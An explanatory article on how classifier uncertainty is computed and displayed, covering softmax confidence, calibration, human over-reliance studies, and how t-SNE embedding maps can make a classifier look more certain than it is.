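# Scatter plots and embedding maps of classifier uncertainty: do they help people understand a model or lead them to over-trust it?

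## What is classifier uncertainty, and how can it be drawn?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, apps that identify plants and software that sorts medical scans all contain classifiers. Most classifiers also give each class a probability, and "classifier uncertainty" usually means how spread out those probabilities are. Designers show this uncertainty as a percentage, a bar, a dot in a scatter plot, or a position on a two-dimensional map of the whole dataset. They hope this will help people accept the classifier's correct labels and reject its wrong ones. But a detailed picture may make the classifier look more competent than it is, leading people to accept more of its labels whether or not they are correct.

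### From scores to probabilities

A neural network classifier works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the image into a feature vector, the list of numbers by which the network represents the input. Its last layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

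Here zₖ is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to one. Confidence is the largest of the resulting probabilities, as defined in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, Chihuahua, miniature pinscher and Havanese, and gives one blurry photograph the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum, about 11.21, gives probabilities of roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is Chihuahua and the confidence is 66%.

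Confidence ignores how the other 34% splits. Predictive entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three classes it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The blurry photograph's entropy is about 0.85. It would drop to 0.64 if the whole 34% went to the miniature pinscher and rise to 0.88 if the two rival breeds shared it equally, though confidence would be 66% in all three cases.

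Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to one, they leave no room for "none of these", and the classifier would still assign a breed to a photograph of a teapot. This limit affects every display built on softmax.

### Calibrated confidence

Whether 66% can be taken at face value depends on how well the classifier's past confidence has matched its accuracy. Confidence is calibrated when the two match, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write this as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, which means that among all predictions made with confidence p, a share p has the correct label.

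Calibration is a property of sets of predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single prediction with a confidence of 0.7 is always off, by 0.3 if the label is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Ten predictions at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven are correct. A model can still be overconfident on one group of inputs and underconfident on another, yet appear well calibrated on average because the errors cancel.

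The standard check of calibration is a reliability diagram. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions. On a benchmark of small images with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network stayed close to the diagonal, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. This pattern no longer holds for neural networks in general, though people still repeat it as if it did. Lane cites later work in which recent models, especially those that do not use convolutions (layers that slide small filters across an image), were among the best calibrated, so calibration has to be checked for each model.

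A chart that accurately displays a model's confidence can still mislead people if that confidence doesn't match how often the model is right. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people in the 80% group recognised that the AI was overconfident. That group switched to the AI's wrong answers 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the 70% group, whose AI was calibrated. The AI's help raised the 80% group's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the 70%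 group's by 12.

Warnings helped only partly. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed the AI's calibration in advance and gave feedback during practice. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. But they also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy gain stayed at about 8 points.

### Unfamiliar inputs

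A viewer might want an uncertainty display to show how certain the classifier's prediction is for a case, how that case compares with others, and whether it resembles the training data at all. Softmax confidence addresses the certainty of a single prediction, and comparing cases requires the confidence of the other cases as well. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind absent from the classifier's training.

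Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is more a matter of logic than of bad engineering. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes an airplane from both, and it may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share a feature that separates cats from dogs. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When cut-offs on scores such as confidence and entropy were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The reverse mistake occurs when a familiar photograph gets low confidence because it contains several objects and more than one label fits.

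Many neural networks use ReLU units, which can lead them to give confident answers on inputs far from their training data. ReLU units make the network's scores piecewise linear functions of the input. Far from the training data, the scores tend to keep growing linearly, so the gaps between them widen, and softmax turns wide gaps into a probability near one for the top class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always behave this way.

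Another approach is to check whether a new input's feature vector lies far from those of the training examples. In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based checks were better at spotting unfamiliar inputs, while confidence-based checks were better at spotting likely errors. But feature-based checks can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with the cats', so the two are already mixed before any map is drawn from those features. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance (0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing).

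### Seven ways to draw one prediction

*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) describes a useful set of displays assembled for an experiment on trust in a dog-breed classifier. Here are those displays applied to the blurry Chihuahua.

| Display | What the viewer sees | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "Chihuahua" | Nothing about uncertainty |
| Percentage | "Chihuahua, 66%" | The confidence |
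| One bar | A bar filled to 66% | The same number as a length |
| Two bars | 66% for Chihuahua beside 24% for miniature pinscher | The strongest rival |
| Strip of points | A large dot at 66% on a vertical scale, with smaller dots for 24 other photographs | How this confidence compares with the rest |
| Strip with density curve | The same dots, with a curve that bulges where they crowd together | The overall shape of the confidences |
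| Embedding map | A large dot among smaller ones, near photographs with similar feature vectors | Which inputs the network represents in a similar way |

The single bar shows the same information as the percentage. A second bar adds information when there are three classes, but the experiment had only two ("dog breed A" and "not dog breed A"), so the second bar was always 100% minus the first.

The strip adds new information by showing how one photograph's confidence compares with the others. A confidence of 66% looks weak if most of the other photographs sit above 90%, and ordinary if they cluster around 65%. The strip cannot reveal miscalibration, because adding ten points to every confidence would leave the dots in the same order. The density curve contains no data beyond the dots, and with only 25 of them, its shape depends a good deal on how heavily the designer smooths it.

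To make an embedding map, software reduces the images' feature vectors to two coordinates per image. The dimensionality reduction method here is t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours near each other. Iuzzolino and colleagues place the map at the most transparent end of their range, but unlike the strip, it has no axis for confidence. Their map used colour for the breed and size to mark the current image, which seems to leave viewers to judge certainty from position, perhaps by whether an image is deep inside a cluster or between two. A designer can instead colour the points by confidence or entropy, so that colour shows the classifier's probabilities while position reflects its features. The map is also the only one of the seven displays that is relevant to unfamiliar inputs, although the dogs among the cats show its weakness there.

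### Trust, reliance and agreement

Trust in a classifier is different from reliance on it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that draws on cases such as autopilots and paper mills, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of keeping the model's output or overriding it. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. In the first round of the city-photograph experiment, the three groups reported similar trust in the AI but took its advice at quite different rates.

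Over-reliance means keeping the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a model and how far it deserves trust, so it depends on both the person and the model, whereas calibrated confidence is a property of the model alone. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses that trust should follow what the system can do under the conditions users meet, and that a high or low overall score does not show whether it does. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a classifier excels on sharp photographs and fails on blurry ones. Someone who trusts it moderately on both may be well calibrated on average, but their trust has no resolution.

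In practice, many experiments use a single number, the share of cases in which people go along with the model. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used it to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. It measures neither very well, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues' figures in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) show. Their study asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw the separate verdicts it gave from the photographs and from the specifications, with written explanations. Neither display was a confidence chart, but the same calculation applies to any display. In each cell below, the first figure is the verdict-only group's share of all decisions and the second is the other group's.

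| | Person keeps the output | Person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Correct reliance: 50.8%, 58.0% | Under-reliance: 24.2%, 17.0% |
| **Model wrong** | Over-reliance: 14.1%, 16.1% | Correct override: 10.9%, 8.9% |

People who saw the richer display agreed with the AI more often (74% against 65%) and made more correct decisions (67% against 62%), but they caught fewer of the AI's errors (35% against 44%). Accuracy rose because the AI was right three times out of four, so almost anything that increased agreement would also increase accuracy. Someone who accepted every output would have scored 75%, better than either group, without catching any errors. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same increase in agreement would have lowered accuracy. The fall in caught errors is less certain than the other results. It was not statistically detectable across all four versions of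 the display, but it was when the researchers pooled the versions with separate verdicts and compared them with those without (36% against 42%).

The same rate of agreement with an AI can produce very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only wrong outputs, and 33% if the person overrides only right ones.

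The four-way count treats a person as over-reliant if they accept a wrong breed label from the classifier, even if they would have chosen the same label unaided and the classifier may not have influenced them. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 addressed this by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's, so that researchers could see whether they changed their minds.

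Grading by outcome also relies on hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes judging the strategy instead, so that deferring is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and its user 65%, accepting every label is a reasonable policy, even though one label in five would count as over-reliance when graded by outcome. A picture of uncertainty improves on that policy only if it helps the user find the wrong labels.

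## How does t-SNE turn a classifier's features into a map?

An embedding map could help people find the inputs a classifier gets wrong if those inputs tended to appear in recognisable places, such as the edge of a cluster or the gap between two clusters. A point's position depends on choices made by the map's designer. The designer picks a layer of the network, records its output for every input, reduces each output to two coordinates and colours the points.

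In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) applied this procedure to several collections of small images, including handwritten digits. They ran 2,000 test digits through a trained network and recorded the output of its last hidden layer, a feature vector of 1,000 numbers for each image. They used t-SNE to reduce each vector to two coordinates, then coloured each point by its true class and marked the network's errors with triangles in the colour of the wrongly predicted class. Several triangles were stray points among digits of another class, where someone looking for errors could notice them.

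### Choosing the numbers to plot

A tidy map doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. Rauber and colleagues also mapped the digits' raw pixels and the last hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights. They scored each map by the share of a point's six nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class. The pixels scored 89% and the untrained network 84%, because handwritten digits are fairly easy to tell apart. Training made the clusters much more distinct.

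The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a harder example, a network that separates cats from automobiles using feature vectors of 16 numbers. On the map of the untrained network, about 62% of points have a nearest neighbour of the same class. Training raises this to 78%, so although the trained map shows two separate clumps, more than a fifth of its points still have a nearest neighbour from the other class.

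The choice of layer determines which similarities the map can show. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted successive layers of a network trained on ten kinds of photographs. Cats and dogs, the hardest pair to separate, stayed joined until the final output, where they split into two clusters. Some cats, which the network had misclassified with high confidence, ended up at one end of the dog cluster. In a second network, trained on pictures of clothing, the early layers separated bags with raised straps from clutches and satchels. The two clusters merged in the late layers, because the network was trained only to label them all as bags. So a map of an early layer can show differences in appearance that have no bearing on the label and that a map of a late layer can hide.

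Designers can also plot the raw class scores or the probabilities, and the choice between them changes what distance means. Scores keep differences that softmax discards. Adding ten to each of the blurry Chihuahua's scores doesn't change its probabilities but moves the scores about 17 units, so a map of scores could separate two images with the same probabilities. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) draws a similar distinction for pictures that highlight the pixels behind a label. A raw score reflects the evidence for or against one class, whereas a class's probability can also fall because another class has become more likely.

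On a map of probabilities, two photographs that look nothing alike will appear close together if the classifier splits its probability among the breeds in the same way for both. With three classes, the designer doesn't need t-SNE, because three numbers that add up to one can be plotted exactly on a flat triangle, with a class at each corner and the most uncertain cases in the middle. The probabilities for ten classes can't be plotted exactly on a plane, although Hoyt and Owen found that most of their photographs had only one or two classes with a non-negligible probability.

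Whoever makes the map chooses the colours separately from the positions. Suppose a network labels a Havanese "Chihuahua" and its point lands deep in the Chihuahua cluster. Colouring by true class makes the point stand out, but this requires the correct label, which someone judging a new photograph doesn't have. Colouring by predicted class makes the point blend in, and can make a map of a late layer look better organised than it is, because the same network produced both the positions and the colours. Colouring by confidence exposes the mistake only if the network was unsure, so the labels of the confidently mislabelled cats would look as reliable as those of the dogs around them.

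### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Once the designer has a feature vector for each input, t-SNE converts the distances between them into probabilities. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, define the probability that input i would pick input j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the feature vector of input i, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is its distance from input j, and the sum runs over every input except i. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on input i with width σᵢ. A wider curve gives distant inputs a larger share.

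In this example, three photographs lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 9 from a fourth. With a width of 1, the three exponentials add up to about 0.986, and dividing each exponential by this total gives the probabilities. The last column repeats the calculation with a width of 2.

| Neighbour | Squared distance | Exponential, width 1 | Probability, width 1 | Probability, width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
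| A | 1 | 0.607 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| B | 2 | 0.368 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| C | 9 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

At width 1, neighbour C barely counts, although it is only three times as far away as A.

The user doesn't set the widths directly. They choose a perplexity, and the software searches for the width that gives each input that perplexity, defined as

Perp(Pᵢ) = 2^H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

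H measures how evenly an input's probability spreads over its neighbours. It is an entropy, but it is unrelated to the classifier's predictive entropy over classes. Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. In the example, perplexity is about 2.05 at width 1, because the photograph effectively has two neighbours, and about 2.8 at width 2.

Because every input gets the same perplexity, t-SNE uses narrow curves where the data are dense and wide ones where they are sparse. If the three neighbours were ten times farther away, at squared distances of 100, 200 and 900, the software would set the width to 10 and get the same probabilities. The formula is softmax again, applied to negative squared distances, and it has the same limitation. An input's neighbour probabilities always add up to one, even if nothing in the dataset resembles it.

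Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities and describe the results as fairly robust within that range. However, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) found in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* that a low perplexity tends to break a map into small clusters that don't exist in the data. Poličar, Stražar and Zupan (2024) note in *openTSNE* that a high perplexity can blur small, real clusters.

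The probabilities are not yet symmetric. A photograph on the fringe of a group may have A as its closest neighbour while A has several closer ones. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of inputs, n, so that the values for all pairs add up to one:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

With four photographs, if p(j|i) is 0.62 and p(i|j) is 0.50, then pᵢⱼ is their average, 0.56, divided by 4, or 0.14. Averaging matters most for outliers. Other inputs give an outlier almost no probability, but its own probabilities still add up to one, so averaging ensures that they have some influence on where its point goes.

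### Placing the points

t-SNE then looks for positions in the plane that reproduce these values. For points at positions yᵢ and yⱼ, it measures similarity with a t-distribution, which gives the method its name:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The sum runs over all pairs of different points. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian here too, and it had what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. A flat map therefore has far too little space for the points that should sit at a moderate distance, and many small attractions squash them together in the middle.

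The t-distribution relieves the crowding because it has heavier tails, so similarity falls off more slowly with distance. In the example, A's probability was about 55 times C's. If A sits 0.5 units from the photograph on the map, and we ignore the pull of all other points, a Gaussian with the earlier method's settings would match that ratio by putting C about 2.1 units away. The t-distribution would put C about 8.2 units away. C was three times as far from the photograph as A in the data, and is now about 16 times as far on the map. This stretching opens white space between clusters, but Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the width of that space is a poor guide to how distinct the clusters were.

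To score a layout, t-SNE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

C = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The score C is zero when the map's similarities match the data's exactly, and some mismatches raise it more than others. If a pair has a similarity of 0.1 in the data but 0.01 on the map, it adds 0.23 to C (using natural logarithms). If the two values are swapped, so that dissimilar inputs sit too close together, the pair contributes −0.02. This second mistake raises C only indirectly, by leaving less similarity for other pairs that need it. t-SNE therefore does much more to keep similar inputs together than to keep dissimilar ones apart.

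The software starts with the points in a small random cloud and improves the layout by gradient descent, repeatedly moving each point in the direction that lowers C fastest. The gradient for point i is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

The difference pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ acts like a spring between two points on the map. It is positive when the points are too far apart for their similarity in the data, so the step pulls them together, and negative when they are too close, so the step pushes them apart.

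Points can get stuck on the wrong side of the map, so t-SNE starts with a phase called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every pᵢⱼ by four for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. Attraction then outweighs repulsion, and neighbours gather into tight clumps, leaving empty space that whole clumps can move through. Current software typically uses a factor of 12, according to Poličar and colleagues.

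Even so, the process can settle on different layouts in different runs, because C has many local minima, which are layouts that no small movement can improve. With a random start, the clusters are often arranged arbitrarily relative to one another. The Chihuahuas might land beside the miniature pinschers in one run and across the map from them in the next. Poličar and colleagues start from a PCA layout by default, which usually gives a more coherent overall arrangement.

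### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is much simpler. It finds the directions in which the feature vectors vary most and uses the first two as the axes of the plot. Each input's coordinates are

y = W(x − m)

where m is the average feature vector and W is a matrix whose two rows hold those directions. The same W applies to every input, so a photograph whose features lie exactly halfway between those of two others will appear exactly halfway between them on the plot. t-SNE offers no such guarantee. In a map of human genomes by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, PCA placed many people of mixed continental ancestry between the groups they descend from. t-SNE can place such people inside a single cluster.

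PCA's weakness is that its two straight axes can leave out much of the variation in the data. When de Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia, the first two PCA directions captured less than 7% of the variation and the plot was a blur. t-SNE showed clusters for recognisable topics. Across their four datasets, t-SNE preserved local structure best, and PCA was among the best at preserving the overall layout. Many designers first use PCA to cut each feature vector to 30 or 50 numbers, then run t-SNE on those.

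Like t-SNE, UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, but de Bodt and colleagues explain that its attraction is stronger, which makes clusters tighter. On the Wikipedia data, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out subtopics such as individual countries. A classifier can therefore look more decisive on a UMAP plot than on a t-SNE plot, even though its predictions are the same.

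### New inputs and missing confidence

A classifier in use keeps receiving new inputs. PCA can place them on the map immediately with the matrix it has already computed, but t-SNE gives coordinates only for the inputs it started with and provides no rule for adding others. Liu and colleagues note that standard UMAP also lacks such a rule. Running t-SNE again with the new inputs included may rearrange the map that users have learned to read.

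Poličar and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to hold the old points still and move only the new one until it settles. The software computes the new input's neighbour probabilities over the old inputs, and these again add up to one. A photograph of a teapot would therefore get a place on a map of dogs, and its position alone would not show how far its features are from those of every dog.

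t-SNE doesn't use the classifier's confidence either. Its objective C depends only on distances between feature vectors, and van der Maaten and Hinton used class labels only to colour the finished map. Halving all of a classifier's raw scores would lower its confidence on the blurry Chihuahua from 66% to 50%, but wouldn't move any points on a map of its features.

A point's position may still be related to the classifier's confidence, because the network's last layer computes the scores from the same features that t-SNE uses. An image whose features lie near the boundary between two breeds will get similar scores for both. But t-SNE isn't designed to keep that image between the two clusters, and Liu and colleagues found images with high predictive entropy inside well-separated clusters. Some designers have responded by building the classifier's probabilities into the layout.

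### An example from breast cancer images

In *Explanation and Use of Uncertainty Quantified by Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Thiagarajan, Khairnar and Ghosh (2021) used t-SNE to explain why a classifier was unsure about some images. Their data were 277,524 small patches from microscope slides of breast tissue. Pathologists had marked each patch as positive or negative for a common type of cancer, and a fifth were kept for testing.

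Their network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Drawing the weights several times gives several predictions for the same patch, and the variance of those predictions is the epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the model. This differs from predictive entropy. If every draw gives a patch a 50% chance of being positive, its entropy is at the maximum but its epistemic uncertainty is zero.

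Thiagarajan and colleagues rescaled this uncertainty to run from 0 to 1 and split the test patches into low (up to 0.01), medium (up to 0.1) and high groups. They then ran t-SNE on the groups and plotted each in three dimensions, with the points coloured by class. The positive and negative patches were clearly separated in the low-uncertainty plot, formed clusters with a lot of overlap in the medium plot, and were thoroughly mixed in the high plot. They inferred that the network's uncertainty is low for patches whose classes are separable and high for the others.

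That is plausible, since a patch with features of both classes could have mixed neighbours and unstable predictions. But the plots are weaker evidence about the network than they seem. The vectors that went into t-SNE had 7,500 numbers, the same as a patch (50 by 50 pixels in three colours), so the input was apparently the raw image and not a hidden layer. In that case, the plots show which patches have similar pixels, regardless of what the network has learned. The researchers also sorted the patches by uncertainty before plotting them, so a viewer learns how uncertain a patch is from which plot it appears in, not from its position within that plot.

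The researchers got the study's most practical result without a map, by setting a cut-off on aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from noise in the data. Accuracy was 94.6% on the 77% of test patches below the cut-off, compared with about 88% on the whole test set. They proposed sending the other 23% of patches to a human expert.

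## Does a point's place on the map show how uncertain the classifier is?

A point's position on an embedding map can mislead people about how certain the classifier is. People tend to assume that the classifier is certain about a point deep inside a cluster and uncertain about one between two clusters, and they expect an unusual input to lie far from all other points. All three readings assume that t-SNE preserves the relevant structure of the data in two dimensions. Mathematicians have proved that it does in some cases, but more recent proofs and experiments show how it can fail.

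### Proofs that separate clusters stay separate

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that during early exaggeration, t-SNE's opening phase, each cluster contracts rapidly on the map if the clusters in the data are distinct enough. The proof does not rule out two clusters landing on top of each other. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) rules this out for some kinds of data by tracking the centre of each cluster and showing that the centres stay apart.

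They count a map as good only if any two points from the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point in another cluster. To guarantee such a map, they place two main conditions on the data. In these conditions, b is a typical squared distance between inputs in the same cluster, n is the number of inputs, and γ is a positive number that sets how strict each condition is.

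- Within a cluster, no two inputs have a squared distance below b / (1 + γ), and each input has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Between two clusters, every squared distance is at least (1 + γ ln n) times the larger of their two values of b.

With 10,000 inputs and γ = 0.1, the second condition only requires images from different clusters to be about 1.4 times as far apart as typical images from the same cluster. The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because two nearly identical photographs of one dog would violate it. Raising γ loosens the first condition but tightens the second.

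When the data meet the required conditions, t-SNE can separate clusters much better than a linear projection. For round, bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, Arora and colleagues require a distance between centres of roughly the fourth root of d, while a random projection onto a plane requires roughly the square root of d. For feature vectors of 512 numbers, these distances are about 5 and 23, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

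These guarantees don't quite match how people use t-SNE. Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that both proofs cover only the early exaggeration phase. The proofs also require an exaggeration factor that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas the usual setting is 12. In Li and Mossel's trials, the layout at the end of early exaggeration differed significantly from the final one.

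Real data rarely meet the conditions either. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found violations in every dataset they checked. In one standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within clusters were less similar than Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires. Yang and colleagues also found five datasets, including radar profiles of forests and simulated particle collisions, whose similarities formed clear groups that t-SNE failed to show. On the three smallest, they tried other settings and better optimisers, but the groups still did not appear. A different method did show the groups, even though its layouts scored worse than t-SNE's on t-SNE's own objective.

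None of those five datasets consisted of features from a trained classifier. Training pulls the classes apart, so late-layer features may be an easier case. But even where the guarantee holds, it only ensures that distinct clusters in the data appear as distinct clusters on the map. Someone looking at a map has to infer the reverse, that clusters that look distinct on the map are also distinct in the data, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

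### Adding one point to a frozen map

Liu and colleagues wanted to know where t-SNE would put an input that lies between two clusters. Their leave-one-out map resembles the method that openTSNE uses to add new inputs to a finished map. It works as follows:

1. Run t-SNE on the n inputs and freeze the resulting points.
2. Add one new input, x, and compute its similarity vᵢ to each existing input in the usual way.
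3. For each possible position y of the new point, calculate the part of t-SNE's objective that depends on y.
4. Place the new point where this loss is lowest.

The loss is

L(y; x) = −2 Σᵢ vᵢ log w(yᵢ, y) + log Z

where w(yᵢ, y) = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − y‖²) and Z is the sum of w over all pairs of points, including the new one. The first term falls as the new point approaches inputs that it resembles, and the second rises as it crowds other points. The researchers used this to study t-SNE itself, because sliding x through the feature space shows how the method treats everything between the inputs it was given.

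Freezing the map makes sense only if an extra input would barely move the other points. To check this, the researchers ran t-SNE with and without an extra input and measured how much the layout changed relative to its overall size. The change was about 4% for features from an image classifier, and 3% to 8% across four datasets at the settings they highlight. They started the second run from the first run's layout, so the test shows that a finished map is stable, but not that a fresh run would reproduce it.

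In the main demonstration, they drew 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The clouds were already two-dimensional, so t-SNE could in principle have copied them exactly, but it produced two well-separated clusters. The researchers then moved an extra input in a straight line from the centre of the first cloud to the centre of the second. Its point on the map was still with the first cluster at 47% of the way and had jumped across the gap to the second at 48%.

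The jump occurs because attraction weakens with distance. The pull between two points r apart on the map is proportional to r / (1 + r²), which peaks at r = 1 and then declines. Suppose two equally large clusters lie 10 units to the left and right of a new point that is equally similar to both. Each cluster pulls with strength 10/101, or 0.099. If the point drifts one unit to the right, the pull from the right grows to 9/82, or 0.110, while the pull from the left drops to 11/122, or 0.090, so the point keeps moving right. Ordinary springs pull harder the more they stretch, so two of them would bring the point back to the middle.

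Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this for two equally large clusters that are far apart compared with their widths. Up to constant factors, the force on a new point near the middle is

(y∥ − y⊥) / ‖θ‖² + εθ / ‖θ‖²

Here θ is the position of one cluster measured from the midpoint, y∥ is the component of the new point's position along the line between the clusters, and y⊥ is the component at right angles to it. The plus sign on y∥ means the force pushes the point away from the midpoint towards a cluster, and the minus sign on y⊥ means it pulls the point onto the line. The number ε measures how much more the input resembles one cluster than the other, and even a small value can determine which way the point goes.

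The researchers call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because overlapping groups look cleanly separated. A photograph halfway between a Chihuahua and a miniature pinscher might get about 50% confidence for each breed, yet its point could land on the edge of either cluster. So an empty gap on the map is poor evidence that the dataset has no ambiguous images.

A second problem, the fracture-inducing discontinuity, produces small false clusters when perplexity is too low. At a perplexity of 5, the loss for the same two clouds had many small hollows where a point could get stuck. As the extra input moved steadily from one centre to the other, its point moved in irregular jumps. On a map of a classifier's features, someone could mistake one of these false clusters for a distinct kind of image that is hard for the classifier.

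Raising the perplexity usually reduces fractures, but it doesn't prevent false gaps. When the researchers mapped points from a smooth, rolled-up sheet at a perplexity of 150, t-SNE still split the sheet in two.

### Measuring how secure a point is

Liu and colleagues devised a score for each problem, and neither requires labels. The perturbation score looks for false separation. The software shifts an input's feature vector by a fixed length λ, finds the new best position for its point while holding the others still, and records how far the point moves. It tries six shifts, forwards and backwards along the three directions in which the data vary most, and keeps the largest movement:

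score(i) = max ‖fᵢ(xᵢ + λe) − yᵢ‖, over e in {±e₁, ±e₂, ±e₃}

Here fᵢ is the leave-one-out map for input i. A point in the middle of a secure cluster should move only a little, while a point that could almost as easily have joined another cluster may move far. The exact calculation took 35 seconds per point on a laptop for a map of 5,000 images, and shortcuts cut the average to about half a second. One shortcut scores only the points at the edges of clusters, where most of the high scores occur.

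The singularity score is designed to find fractures. Each point sits at a local minimum of the loss, and the score is 1 / λₘᵢₙ, where λₘᵢₙ is the curvature at that minimum in the flattest direction (the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian matrix). When this curvature is close to zero, the score is high, and a tiny change in the input can move the point a long way.

In data on 421 mouse stem cells, high singularity scores were scattered across the map at a perplexity of 4. At a perplexity of 25, the scores rose or fell with distance from the cluster centre in four of the five groups, and the highest scores were mostly at the edges. The researchers suggest raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly, but not much further.

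### Texture photographs among the deer and trucks

Liu and colleagues also used the perturbation score to test whether unfamiliar inputs stand apart on a map. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as deer, trucks and automobiles. They gave it 2,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes. Then they ran t-SNE on the 512-number feature vectors of all 3,000 images, at a perplexity of 100.

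Some of the texture photographs landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles, where a viewer without labels could easily have taken them for ordinary members of those classes. In the original features, these textures appeared to resemble both the familiar photographs and the other textures, so their membership was less certain than it looked on the map.

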